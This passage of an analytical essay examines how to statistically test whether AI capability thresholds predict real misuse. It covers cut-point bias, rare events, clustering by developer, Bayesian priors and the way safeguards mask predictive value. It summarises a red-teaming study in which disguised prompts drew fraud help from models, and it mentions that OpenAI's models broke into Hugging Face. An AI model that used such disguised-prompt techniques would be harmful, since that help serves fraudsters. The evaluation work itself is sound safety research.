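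Levis and colleagues tested whether this also happens with real patients. They pooled 100 studies of a nine-question depression questionnaire, with 44,503 participants, and treated the pool as the whole population. The cut-point with the highest Youden index in that population was 8. They then drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people and found the best cut-point in each. It ranged from 2 to 21 and was 8 in only 17% of the samples. On average, the sensitivity estimated at the chosen cut-points was 6.4 percentage points too high, while specificity was off by less than one point. With 1,000 people per sample, the overestimate of sensitivity fell to 1.8 points. When they used a cut-point of 8 in every sample, the average error was below one point at every sample size.

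A sample of 100 people contained about ten with depression, close to the eight misused models in the example. The average error was 6.4 points even though the questionnaire is a fairly good test, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 82%. Chance can inflate the apparent accuracy of a weaker test by more. The cut-points also varied widely, and Levis and colleagues point out that researchers often attribute an unusual one to special features of their patients when chance would explain it. AI researchers who found different cut-points for open and closed models could easily make the same mistake.

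### Less visible searches

Even if researchers fix the cut-point in advance, they can overstate its accuracy by testing several benchmarks and reporting the best result. Suppose five hacking benchmarks have no predictive value and are unrelated to one another, and the cut-point on each flags 14 of the 40 models. Any one benchmark would have a Youden index of 0.34 or more about 8% of the time, but the best of the five would reach that level about 35% of the time. If the researchers also searched for the best cut-point on each benchmark, the highest index would be about 0.40 or more half the time, by the large-sample formula. Scores on real benchmarks tend to rise together, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. Medical imaging studies have a similar problem when researchers test dozens of image features and search for a cut-point on each. *False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies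 with Texture Features* therefore corrects such studies for both the cut-point search and the number of tests.

Researchers have just as much freedom in choosing the outcome. A researcher might look for misuse after 6, 12 or 18 months, and count cases that caused any loss, losses over $100,000, or losses over $1 million. Combined with the five benchmarks, these options give 45 possible analyses before the researcher chooses a cut-point. The researcher may run only a few of them, with a good reason for each, and still end up with the most flattering one.

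Developers can also move a threshold when a model gets close to it. In the example, nobody misused the models ranked 13th and 14th. If the developers redefined the threshold so that it flagged only 12 models, the positive predictive value would rise from 43% to 50%, though the test would be no better. A developer can also redefine a threshold before any misuse has happened, to avoid delaying a release. If nobody then misuses the model, it counts as a correct clearance instead of a false alarm.

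### Revising thresholds without losing the evidence

A developer can reply that thresholds have to change as knowledge grows. Gekker and colleagues want thresholds settled before testing starts, but they also say that defining every threat in advance is often unfeasible, and they recommend refining threat models as the work goes on. OpenAI started rewriting its framework after its own models broke into Hugging Face, and it was reasonable to learn from that incident. Keeping a threshold known to be wrong just to protect a statistical study could be dangerous.

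This is a good argument for changing the policy, but it doesn't justify applying the new threshold to old models and presenting the result as a successful prediction. Researchers can freeze each version of the threshold on the day it takes effect and test it only on models released afterwards. If a company replaces version 1 with version 2, researchers can apply both to new models and see whether the revision was an improvement. They can also try version 2 on older models, as long as they label the result exploratory.

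The drawback is that each version applies to few models. If ten comparable models came out in a year and the base rate stayed at 20%, a threshold that lasted one year would apply to about two misused models. Researchers can pool the versions by judging each model against the threshold in force on its release date. Pooling tests how well the developers' practice of setting thresholds works over time, but it can't show whether any particular threshold was right.

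Freezing a threshold is more convincing if outsiders can check the date. In a preregistration, researchers deposit their plan in a public archive before they see the results, as Levis and colleagues did with theirs, and OpenAI has preregistered a forecast of how a model would behave in deployment. For a study of misuse, the plan should name the following:

- the benchmark and its version, and the cut-point or the exact rule for choosing one
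- the kinds of misuse, the severity level and the follow-up period
- the main measure of accuracy, and the value of r if the researchers use net benefit
- the treatment of models with missing scores or uncertain outcomes

Researchers who depart from the plan can say so and publish both the planned and the revised results. They should also list every cut-point, benchmark and outcome they tried, including those that produced nothing useful, because readers can't correct for a search they don't know about.

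### Why reusing the same models helps little

Researchers without later models to test often use internal validation, where part of the data is used to check the rest. In the simplest version, they choose the cut-point on one half of the sample and measure its accuracy on the other. This removes the bias in principle. But with eight misused models, the second half would contain four on average, and with four, the measured sensitivity could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. In nearly a quarter of random splits, one half would get two misused models or fewer. A researcher could also repeat the split until the result looked good. If closely related models landed in both halves, the check would not be independent.

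Cross-validation wastes less data, because each part of the sample serves as the test set in turn. Faraggi and Simon (1996), in *A simulation study of cross-validation*, found that cross-validation, like correcting the p-value, gives roughly the right rate of false positives. But it can't make the estimates precise. *Comparison of multivariable methods for determining cutpoints of biomarkers* found that bias grew as samples shrank for every method it tested, including a split-sample method.

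In bootstrapping, the researchers draw 40 models at random from their 40, allowing repeats, and choose the best cut-point in this new sample. They then apply that cut-point to the original 40 and record how much its Youden index drops. They repeat this many times. The average drop estimates how much the search exaggerates accuracy, and they subtract it from the published figure.

Bootstrapping is worth doing, but every sample draws its misused models from the same eight. The one ranked 32nd would be missing from about 36% of the samples. Without it, a developer could catch every misused model by flagging the top 19, but with it the developer would need to flag the top 32. Bootstrapping can show that the result depends on this one model, but not whether such models are common. Holländer and colleagues had far more cases, since about half of their patients relapsed, developed a second cancer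 or died within five years. Even so, bootstrapping widened their interval for the relative risk from 1.3–4.4 to 0.7–6.0, which includes no effect.

None of these methods corrects for choices the researchers made before resampling. If they tried five benchmarks, picked the one that looked most accurate and bootstrapped only that one, their choice would still inflate the accuracy estimate. To correct for this, they would have to repeat the choice among all five in every bootstrap sample.

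### What to report

Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for medical studies of prediction models, authors should explain how they chose any threshold for classifying people, justify the size of the study, and state where readers can find the protocol and registration. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* adds a requirement that authors say which cut-points they specified in advance and which they found by exploring the data. Although it was written for dental research, AI studies could adopt this requirement unchanged.

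Levis and colleagues want researchers to publish the accuracy of every possible cut-point, not just the best one. For 40 models this takes a table of 40 rows, and a reader who thinks missing one case of misuse is as bad as 50 false alarms can use it to choose a different cut-point from the one the researchers chose.

Checklists work only if reviewers apply them properly. *A tailored fit that doesn't fit all* (Arredondo Montero, 2025) reviewed the literature on diagnostic thresholds and found that studies often derive and test a threshold on the same data, and that reviewers still rate the risk of bias as low. The reviewers assume that researchers fixed the threshold in advance because the paper states one. Readers of AI developers' published policies could make the same mistake, since a dated threshold in a policy doesn't show when the numerical cut-point behind it was chosen.

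## Working with rare outcomes and few models

Good reporting can stop researchers from overstating a test's accuracy, but it can't make up for a shortage of misuse cases. The 40-model example uses a misuse rate of one model in five, which is surely far too high for anything like a biological attack. It also counts the 40 models as independent pieces of evidence, although a few companies make most of the evaluated models.

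### What a flag is worth when misuse is rare

Suppose sensitivity and specificity stay at 75%, but the base rate falls from 20% to 1%. Out of 400 models, people would misuse four. The cut-point would flag three of them and 99 of the other 396, so only 3 of 102 flags would be right.

| Base rate | PPV with sensitivity and specificity of 75% | Likelihood ratio needed for a PPV of 50% |
|---|---|---|
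| 20% | 43% | 4 |
| 10% | 25% | 9 |
| 5% | 14% | 19 |
| 1% | 3% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 999 |

The last column follows from the rule that a flag multiplies the odds of misuse by the likelihood ratio (LR). If the base rate is π, the odds before the test are π / (1 − π). For a flag to be right with probability α or more, the odds after it must be at least α / (1 − α). Dividing the second by the first gives the bound that Pollanen derives in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*:

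LR ≥ [α / (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) / π]

If α is 50%, the first factor is 1. At a base rate of 1%, the second is 99, so a flag is right half the time only if the cut-point is 99 times as likely to flag a misused model as one that was not misused. The cut-point in the example has a likelihood ratio of 3. To reach a ratio of 99 with the same sensitivity, it could wrongly flag only three of the 396 models that were not misused, instead of the 99 it flags now.

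Pollanen estimates that current pretrial tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6 for violent reoffending. In data on 4,743 people from Broward County, Florida, a tool called COMPAS flagged 39.6% of those who later reoffended violently and 9.2% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. In those data, 17.3% of people reoffended violently, and 47% of the tool's flags were correct. If the base rate were 3%, which is closer to the usual rate of violent rearrest before trial, 12% of its flags would be correct.

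Pollanen proves that a developer can't fix this by recalibrating, for instance by converting a score of 60% of tasks solved into a 2% probability of misuse. If the conversion always gives a higher score a higher probability, the same models are above the old cut-point and the converted one. Sensitivity and the false positive rate don't change, so neither does their ratio.

Raising the cut-point can increase the PPV. If the researchers flagged only the top four of the 40 models, the likelihood ratio would be 12, and the PPV at a base rate of 1% would be 11%. But they would miss five of the eight misused models, and the estimate of 12 would depend on a single false alarm.

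How much a low PPV matters depends on what happens after a flag. Pollanen writes about decisions to lock people up, and takes the 50% benchmark from the legal standard of "more likely than not". He doesn't propose it as a fixed rule or rule out using predictions for measures that leave people free. A false alarm about a model may delay a release or inconvenience its users, which is less serious than locking someone up.

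With a base rate of 1%, the set of 400 models has 33 false flags for every correct one, and the unflagged models include one misused model and 297 others. By the net benefit rule, a low PPV is therefore acceptable if a missed case counts more than 33 times as much as a false alarm. If it counts more than 297 times as much, which seems a natural view of pandemic weapons, the developer should safeguard every model, regardless of the cut-point.

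### When nothing has happened

For the most severe harms, there may be no cases. Suppose that none of the 14 flagged models has led to a catastrophe during follow-up. If each model had the same risk p, independently of the others, the chance of no catastrophes would be (1 − p)^14. The upper 95% limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the general formula as 1 − α^(1/n), where n is the number of subjects and α is 0.05 for a 95% limit. For the 14 flagged models, the limit is 19%. If the 26 unflagged models had no catastrophe either, their limit would be 11%, but only because there are more of them. Lowering the limit for flagged models to 1% would take 299 of them without a catastrophe.

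The 19% limit is the highest risk per flagged model that the data don't rule out, not an estimate of the risk. Suppose a threshold's defender thinks the risk is 1% per flagged model, and a critic thinks it is 0.1%, the same as for any other model. The chance of no catastrophe among 14 flagged models is 87% if the defender is right and 99% if the critic is. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right would then give the defender a 47% chance. Their view changes little because the result was almost as likely under one risk as under the other. *Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples* makes the same point about physics experiments that look for very rare processes.

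A count of zero can be strong evidence against a large claimed risk. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that can cause permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at certain doses. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the new rate is below 31%. Likewise, if each flagged model carried a 30% risk of catastrophe, the chance of seeing none from 14 models would be under 1%. Such a record would be strong evidence against a 30% risk, but few defenders of thresholds would claim one that high.

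Zero counts in small samples also often become nonzero as the sample grows. *Bring More Data!* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze, 2019) describes a study of intestinal parasites in wild birds in which none of the first 17 seed-eating birds examined had parasites, but two of the first 30 did.

All this assumes that researchers would have noticed a catastrophe or a serious attempt at one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers who read that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. A released pandemic virus would be hard to miss, but researchers could miss its link to a particular model. Next year's models may also differ from the ones in the record. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for inferring future risks only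 from past experience.

### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, which is how likely the researcher considered each possible risk before seeing the data. The beta distribution is a convenient prior. It acts like imaginary earlier data with *a* catastrophes among *a* + *b* models. After *r* catastrophes among *n* real models, the estimated risk is (*a* + *r*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*). The table shows what four priors imply after no catastrophes among 14 flagged models.

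| Prior | Estimate before the data | Estimate after the data | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: all risks from 0% to 100% equally likely (a = 1, b = 1) | 50% | 6% | 18% |
| Jeffreys: more weight near 0% and 100% (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 50% | 3% | 13% |
| As if one catastrophe among 100 earlier models | 1% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| As if one catastrophe among 1,000 earlier models | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

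The data are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the priors. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) warns of this sensitivity to the prior when the true probability is about 1/n or smaller, which for 14 models is about 7% or less.

Statisticians often pick the uniform or Jeffreys prior to seem neutral. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that both priors give even odds that the risk is above 50%, which hardly anyone believes about a rare event. They prefer priors that include what is already known. Their example is a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, when the old agent caused 15 per 10,000 patients. The usual approximation, 3/n, gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, which is 12 times the old agent's risk.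 With a prior based on the old agent, the limit is 0.11%.

Unlike in the example, no older technology is similar enough to AI models to supply a known rate of catastrophe, so researchers have to take the prior from expert judgement or a risk model. A sceptic and a worried expert will start from different priors, and their final estimates will differ almost as much. Researchers can at least publish the results under both priors, so that readers can see how little the data contributed.

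Deliberately pessimistic inputs don't solve the problem, because they can make a true positive look less likely. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive for a rare genetic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. About one baby in 250,000 had the disorder. This newborn's chance of having it was about 2% when calculated with the upper limit for the false positive rate, and about 5% with the average of their Bayesian estimate. Similarly, a developer who used the upper limit for false alarms would underestimate how often its flags were right.

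### Penalised regression

Researchers usually use logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of misuse, to account for several variables at once. But it can't give a finite estimate of the difference between two groups when one of them has no cases. Suppose the researchers count only severe misuse, and find it for two of the 14 flagged models and none of the 26 unflagged ones. Calculating either the odds ratio or the risk ratio would then require dividing by zero. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists some alternatives. The simplest is to report the difference in risk, which here is 14 percentage points.

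Another option is Firth's correction, which penalises extreme estimates. In a two-by-two table it amounts to adding half a case to each cell. The odds ratio becomes (2.5 × 26.5) / (12.5 × 0.5), or 10.6. This is weak evidence of a link, because even if severe misuse had nothing to do with the score, both cases would involve flagged models about 12% of the time. With no cases in either group, the correction would give an odds ratio of 1.8, only because the unflagged group is larger.

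Firth's method assumes that the true odds ratio is finite and that the zero is due to chance in a small sample. It also uses the Jeffreys prior, which pulls every predicted risk towards 50%. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2016) shows that this overstates rare risks. In the example above, the average predicted risk is 7%, although only 5% of the models had severe misuse. The paper's simplest remedy keeps the odds ratio and shifts all the predictions until they average 5%, which gives about 12% for flagged models and 1.3% for unflagged ones.

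Critics cited in *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction* complain that the built-in prior depends on the data and can change in opaque ways when researchers add or remove variables. This makes it harder to debate than an explicit prior. For example, adding release date to the regression might shift the estimated effect of the score partly because the prior changed.

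Neither method adds information to the data. Šinkovec and colleagues simulated samples of 80 subjects in which about eight (10%) had the outcome. Firth's method detected a true odds ratio of about 16 only around 5% of the time, which is how often such a test should give a false positive when there is no effect. In these simulations, 80% of subjects had the risk factor, which made comparison harder than in the 40-model example. Šinkovec and colleagues still recommend Firth's method over the common practice of collecting data until no cell in the table is zero, which in some simulations took nearly 12 times the original sample.

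### How many models a study needs

The 40-model example gave an AUC of 0.80, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 either side. By the same formula, narrowing the interval to 0.1 either side would take about 30 misused models and 120 others. If only 1% of models were misused, it would still take nearly 30 misused ones, so almost 3,000 models in total.

Medical standards are stricter. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on repeated samples from a large dataset. They concluded that a validation study needs at least 100 people who had the predicted outcome, and ideally 200 or more. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* shows why with a model that predicts which Covid patients will deteriorate. Even if the model's probabilities were exactly right, a study of 100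 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated, could easily make them look wrong. If 20% of AI models were misused, a study would need 500 models to include 100 misused ones.

These numbers assume that each model is independent of the rest. In practice, one developer's models share training data, safeguards, a monitoring team and many customers, so misuse of one makes misuse of the next more likely. Survey statisticians measure the cost of such clustering with the design effect, which *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives as

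design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of models per developer. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0 if models from the same developer are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are identical. With five models per developer and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so 40 models provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. The interval around the AUC would widen by roughly half and come close to including 0.5, which is no better than chance.

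The fastest way to improve the study is to add developers, because more models from the same companies would add little information. If the eight developers each released 100 models, those 800 models would provide about as much information as 26 independent ones.

The ICC of 0.3 is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for misuse. The formula applies to the average risk across all models, and a comparison within developers can lose less precision. If a company has both flagged and unflagged models, the features they share affect both groups and partly cancel out. But if one company made most of the flagged models, researchers can't separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the company. Researchers who ignore clustering will get intervals that are too narrow and p-values that are too small, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care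 practices* warns.

### Counting attempts and near misses

Since severe misuse is so rare, researchers could look for a more common outcome to stand in for it, such as failed attempts. (Trials in which volunteers attempt a harmless version of the task are another substitute, but they don't use misuse data.)

The number of severe cases equals the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. Suppose people make 200 attempts with flagged models, of which 2% succeed, and 200 with unflagged models, of which 0.5% succeed. There would be four severe cases with flagged models and one with unflagged models. A researcher who counted only attempts would find no difference and wrongly reject the threshold.

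Attempts can fairly substitute for successful misuse only if the same share of them succeeds with models above and below the threshold, but the threshold is based on the assumption that these shares differ. Attempts are more useful as the denominator for calculating the success rate in each group.

A near miss is better evidence if the offender got past the obstacle that the evaluation covers. If police arrest someone who has already produced a working toxin, the case is nearly as informative about the model's help as a completed attack would be. A near miss can substitute for a completed attack if something unrelated to the model's ability stopped the offender, such as a tip from a neighbour, but not if the plot failed because the instructions were wrong.

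### Studying fraud instead

Fraud is common enough to give a study thousands of cases. Nearly every popular model will have some cases, so researchers would have to compare rates of fraud instead of asking whether any occurred. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has built a test that could supply the models' scores. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models for help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive.

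Each conversation had 12 fixed prompts, two for each of six stages from planning the crime to scaling it up. One version stated the criminal purpose openly and another disguised it, for example as research for a security talk. GPT-4.1 graded 20,088 test items on two six-point scales, one for how ready the material was to use and one for how far it went beyond what a web search would find. On the first scale, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic information, and 67.5% scored 1 or 2 on the second.

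Two of the models were "uncensored" copies, which gave ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of responses, compared with 5.6% across all models. With disguised prompts, the small uncensored Llama 3.1 8B averaged 3.26 for usable material, compared with 1.45 for the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mai and colleagues found no clear tendency for larger or newer models to help more.

UK AISI's summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, concludes that "safety alignment, not capability level, determines misuse risk". That claim is stronger than the data support. The test measured how much help the models gave, not how much fraud people committed with them, and it didn't include the most capable models with their safeguards removed. Mai and colleagues also found that, among six models that can reason step by step, responses with more reasoning gave more help.

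UK AISI also reports that the most helpful responses came almost entirely from models with weakened or missing safeguards. If each model setting answered the same number of prompts, only about a quarter of the responses containing ready-to-use material came from the two uncensored models.

The effective sample is also smaller than 14 models, because the models come from only five developers and Anthropic made five of them. With an ICC of 0.3 within developers, the 14 models provide about as much information as eight independent ones. Testing on 20,088 items gives precise estimates for these 14 models but helps little in predicting how another model would behave.

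Even if researchers could link enough fraud cases to particular models, the test may miss what fraudsters most want from AI. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) draws on interviews with 145 romance-scam insiders and compares how well an AI agent and a human operator build trust over seven days of conversation. A criminal who needs help holding those conversations may not care whether the model offers information beyond a web search.

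A finding about fraud would carry over to biological weapons only if the ability that the threshold measures were what limits both crimes, which seems doubtful. Many frauds need only fluent text, which models well below any threshold can write, so finding that capability makes no difference to fraud would not refute a biology threshold. Finding that it increases fraud would not confirm one either, because a more capable model still can't supply a laboratory.

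Findings about which models offenders choose may carry over from fraud to terrorism better than findings about what offenders can do. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* describes terrorists' historical preference for cheap and reliable technology, so if fraudsters pick whichever model is cheap and compliant, terrorists might too. This would need checking against actual plots, since someone planning a single attack may be willing to go to more trouble than a fraudster who sends thousands of messages.

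### Accounts or months instead of models

A developer with a million accounts per model could also count the accounts used for misuse. With 40 models and misuse on one account in 10,000, the study would have 4,000 cases instead of eight. But all million accounts on a model share that model's score, along with everything else about it.

If the correlation between accounts on the same model is only 0.0001, misuse rates here typically differ from the average by about as much as the average itself. With a million accounts per model, the design effect is then 101, so the 4,000 cases carry about as much information as 40 independent ones, which is still more than eight.

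Splitting each model's follow-up into months has the same weakness. It turns 40 models into 480 rows, but neighbouring months resemble each other, and one long-running fraud could appear in several of them.

Accounts and months are most useful when the same users get a different model. If a company replaces the model behind its chatbot with a flagged one on a known date, researchers can compare the same accounts before and after. Nothing else that affects misuse could change on that date, and monitoring would have to stay equally good, because unequal detection would distort this comparison too. Several such upgrades at different companies would be more convincing than one.

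Even then, the result would mostly describe ordinary offenders. It would apply to severe misuse only if the few people who attempt it gained from a more capable model in the same way ordinary offenders do. A model that knows more biology might greatly help a trained microbiologist with a grudge but not help a petty fraudster at all, and an average over a million accounts would not show the difference.

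## Separating capability from safeguards, use and release date

When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer adds safeguards to prevent the misuse that the threshold predicts. If the safeguards work, the misuse doesn't happen, and the prediction looks mistaken. A study with thousands of misuse cases would produce precise estimates, but they could still be wrong because of this effect.

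Safeguards can make a capability evaluation look worthless when it is judged by misuse records, even though they don't change how well it measures dangerous ability. Suppose none of the models in the 40-model example had safeguards, and people misused 43% of the 14 flagged models. If developers had instead protected those 14 well enough to cut the risk to 8%, people would have misused about one of them. The misuse rate would then have been roughly the same as among the 26 unflagged models, and the risk ratio would have fallen from 5.6 to about 1. The AUC would have fallen from 0.80 to between 0.49 and 0.59, depending on which flagged model people still misused.

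Safeguards can make models flagged by a threshold appear less likely to be misused than unflagged ones, because someone who gets a refusal from one model may turn to another. If three offenders switched from flagged models to three unflagged ones that nobody else had misused, people would have misused 5 of the 26 unflagged models (19%) and only 1 of the 14 flagged ones (7%).

### High-risk patients who get treated

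Medical risk scores have the same problem. British doctors use a score called QRISK to estimate a patient's chance of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* reports that national guidelines recommend considering statins, which lower that risk, for anyone above 10%. The more closely doctors follow this advice, the fewer high-scoring patients fall ill, and the less accurate the score seems.

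In *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (2017), Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues measured the effect in simulated data. They built a model that predicts patients' risk if they go untreated, then tested it on groups of 1,000 patients, half of whom received a treatment that halved their odds of the outcome. When no patients were treated, the model's AUC was 0.67.

| Who received treatment | AUC if researchers ignore treatment | AUC after excluding treated patients | AUC after excluding and reweighting |
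|---|---|---|---|
| Random patients | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| High-risk patients more often | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Nearly everyone above 18% risk | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Reweighting makes the remaining patients stand in for the excluded ones. If 80% of patients with a given risk profile were treated, each untreated patient with that profile counts as 1 / (1 − 0.8), or five patients. This works when some high-risk patients went untreated. Under the strict 18% rule almost none did, so the few who remained received very large weights and the estimates varied widely between simulations. A capability threshold is a similarly strict rule. If developers safeguard every flagged model, there are no unprotected flagged models to reweight.

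A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a patient with severe lung failure whose predicted chance of survival is 9%. The hospital doesn't offer its artificial lung machine to patients whose predicted chance is below 10%, so the patient dies and the prediction looks correct. Something similar could happen if a developer announced that a model had crossed a hacking threshold and the news attracted hackers to it.

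A fall in accuracy can therefore be a sign that acting on the predictions helped. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, consider a simple case with two groups of patients, where doctors treated nobody until they began using a prediction model to treat the high-risk group. If the AUC then falls, the treatment helped, and if it rises, the treatment did harm. They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start acting on its predictions, it is useless for choosing treatments, because acting on it changed nothing. By the same reasoning, if a threshold predicts misuse equally well after a developer adds safeguards, the developer should doubt that the safeguards work. But a low AUC alone doesn't show that they worked, since a worthless evaluation would also have a low AUC.

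### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change people's behaviour and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a correct public forecast can exist if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast.

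Suppose a forecaster publishes p, the predicted risk of misuse for flagged models, and developers work harder on safeguards when p is higher, so that the actual risk becomes 0.43 × (1 − p). A forecast of 43% would lead to an actual risk of about 25%, and a forecast of 25% to about 32%. A forecast of 30% would be accurate, because 0.43 × 0.70 is about 0.30.

A threshold makes developers' response to a forecast discontinuous. Suppose they add safeguards only if the forecast is at least 20%, and the safeguards cut the risk from 43% to 8%. Any published forecast of 20% or more then leads to a risk of 8%, while any lower forecast leaves the risk at 43%. No published forecast can match the actual risk, however well the forecaster understands the models.

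The modern theory dates from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. It uses D(θ) for the data that result when people act on a predictor θ. If researchers collected their data while people were acting on another predictor, φ, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the new predictor's eventual error into two parts:

error of θ on D(θ) = error of θ on D(φ) + [error of θ on D(θ) − error of θ on D(φ)]

For capability thresholds, θ could be a proposed cut-point and φ the one in force during the study. A study of past records measures only the first term and omits the bracket, which is the change in error from safeguarding a different set of models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a predictor can reduce its error by influencing events as well as by learning about them. A developer graded on how accurately its threshold predicted misuse could improve its grade by weakening the safeguards on the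 models it flagged.

Some institutions predict an outcome so that they can prevent it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. Wisconsin ran such a system from 2012 to 2023. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state did not tell schools how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help the students received. If a student rated high-risk graduated, the state couldn't easily tell whether the prediction was wrong or the help had worked. AI developers can avoid this problem by logging which safeguards each model had and when they changed.

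### Two different risks

van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, argue that researchers should decide which risk they want to predict before they choose a method. For AI models, there are two main candidates:

- the risk as deployed, which is the chance that people misuse a model with whatever safeguards its developer gives it
- the risk without added safeguards, which is the chance that people would have misused it if the developer had released it like an unflagged model

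An insurer will care mostly about a model's risk as deployed, with its safeguards in place. Researchers can estimate this risk directly from the records, but the estimate holds only while developers keep protecting models in the same way. If a developer took a low estimate as proof that a flagged model was harmless and removed its safeguards, the estimate would no longer apply. Van Geloven and colleagues call this the prediction paradox. To check whether a threshold is in the right place, researchers need to estimate the risk without added safeguards.

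If safeguards prevent a share e of the misuse that flagged models would otherwise suffer, the two risks are connected by a simple formula:

risk ratio as deployed = risk ratio without added safeguards × (1 − e)

In the example, e is 82%, so 5.6 × 0.18 gives the observed ratio of 1. A researcher who knew e could divide the observed ratio by 0.18 to recover the original 5.6. But the correction is very sensitive to e. With an observed ratio of 1, the ratio without safeguards would be 2 if e were 50%, and 20 if e were 95%.

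van Geloven and colleagues list three conditions for estimating an untreated risk from records. Researchers must have measured everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. "Untreated" must describe something definite, which for a model might mean ordinary refusal training but no special filter for biology. And some comparable cases must have gone untreated, which is the condition that strict thresholds violate.

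Another option is to count an intervention as part of the outcome, assuming it prevented an imminent event. In AI, this would mean counting both completed misuse and serious attempts that a developer stopped. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (September 2026) notes that Anthropic reported disrupting every case in its latest threat report and using the cases to strengthen its defences. A combined count would include such cases, which a count of completed harm would miss, but it would also rise with better detection, as a count of banned accounts does.

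### Popular models get misused more

Popularity can make a threshold seem to predict misuse better than it does, which is the opposite of the effect safeguards have. The most capable models tend to have the most users, and so the most potential offenders. Suppose one user in ten million commits documented misuse, whatever the model. A model with a million users would then have about a 10% chance of at least one documented case, and a model with ten million users would have about a 63% chance.

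The 40 models in the example could owe their results to this. Sixteen of them are heavily used and 24 lightly used.

| | Flagged models | Misused | Unflagged models | Misused | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily used | 12 | 6 (50%) | 4 | 2 (50%) | 1 |
| Lightly used | 2 | 0 | 22 | 0 | Undefined |
| All | 14 | 6 (43%) | 26 | 2 (8%) | 5.6 |

People misused half of the heavily used models in both the flagged and unflagged groups, and none of the lightly used ones. The overall misuse rate is 5.6 times as high for flagged models as for unflagged ones only because 86% of flagged models are heavily used, compared with 15% of unflagged models.

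The threshold could still be useful. The ratio of 1 among heavily used models is based on only 16 models, so its 95% interval is wide (0.3 to 3.1), and flagged models could carry three times the risk of unflagged ones. Dividing models into "heavily" and "lightly" used is also crude. Researchers who know the number of users can compare cases per million users instead.

### What to adjust for

A confounder affects misuse and is associated with the score for some reason other than being caused by the model's ability. Researchers should adjust for confounders, for instance by comparing only models with similar numbers of users. But they should not adjust for effects of the model's ability that in turn affect misuse. Suppose a model teaches beginners to write malicious code, and researchers compare only offenders who ended up equally skilled. The model would seem to make no difference, because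 the comparison removes the differences in skill that its teaching produced.

The same factor can play either role, depending on how it came about.

| Factor | Confounder if | On the causal path if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | The company was already popular | Users came because the model was more capable |
| Release date | Newer models score higher, while crime and reporting change over time | The developer delayed the release because of the score |
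| Open or closed weights | Company policy settled it before the test | The developer kept the weights closed because of the score |
| Price | Wealthy companies build stronger models and also sell them below cost | Stronger models cost more to run |
| Attackers' skill | Skilled offenders prefer stronger models | Offenders acquired the skill from the model |
| Defences | They improved over the years anyway | Defenders prepared because of a flagged model |
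| Added safeguards | They were planned before the test | The developer added them because of the score |

The right adjustment also depends on the claim. To test whether people who attempt harm succeed more often with a model above the threshold, researchers should hold the number of users constant. A government estimating the total harm a release will cause should include the users the model's ability attracts.

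How researchers treat a developer's response to a flag depends on which risk they are estimating. They don't adjust for the response if they want the risk as deployed. To estimate the risk without added safeguards, they have to estimate what would have happened without the response. Adding a yes-or-no variable for safeguards to a regression can't do this when every flagged model has safeguards and no unflagged model does.

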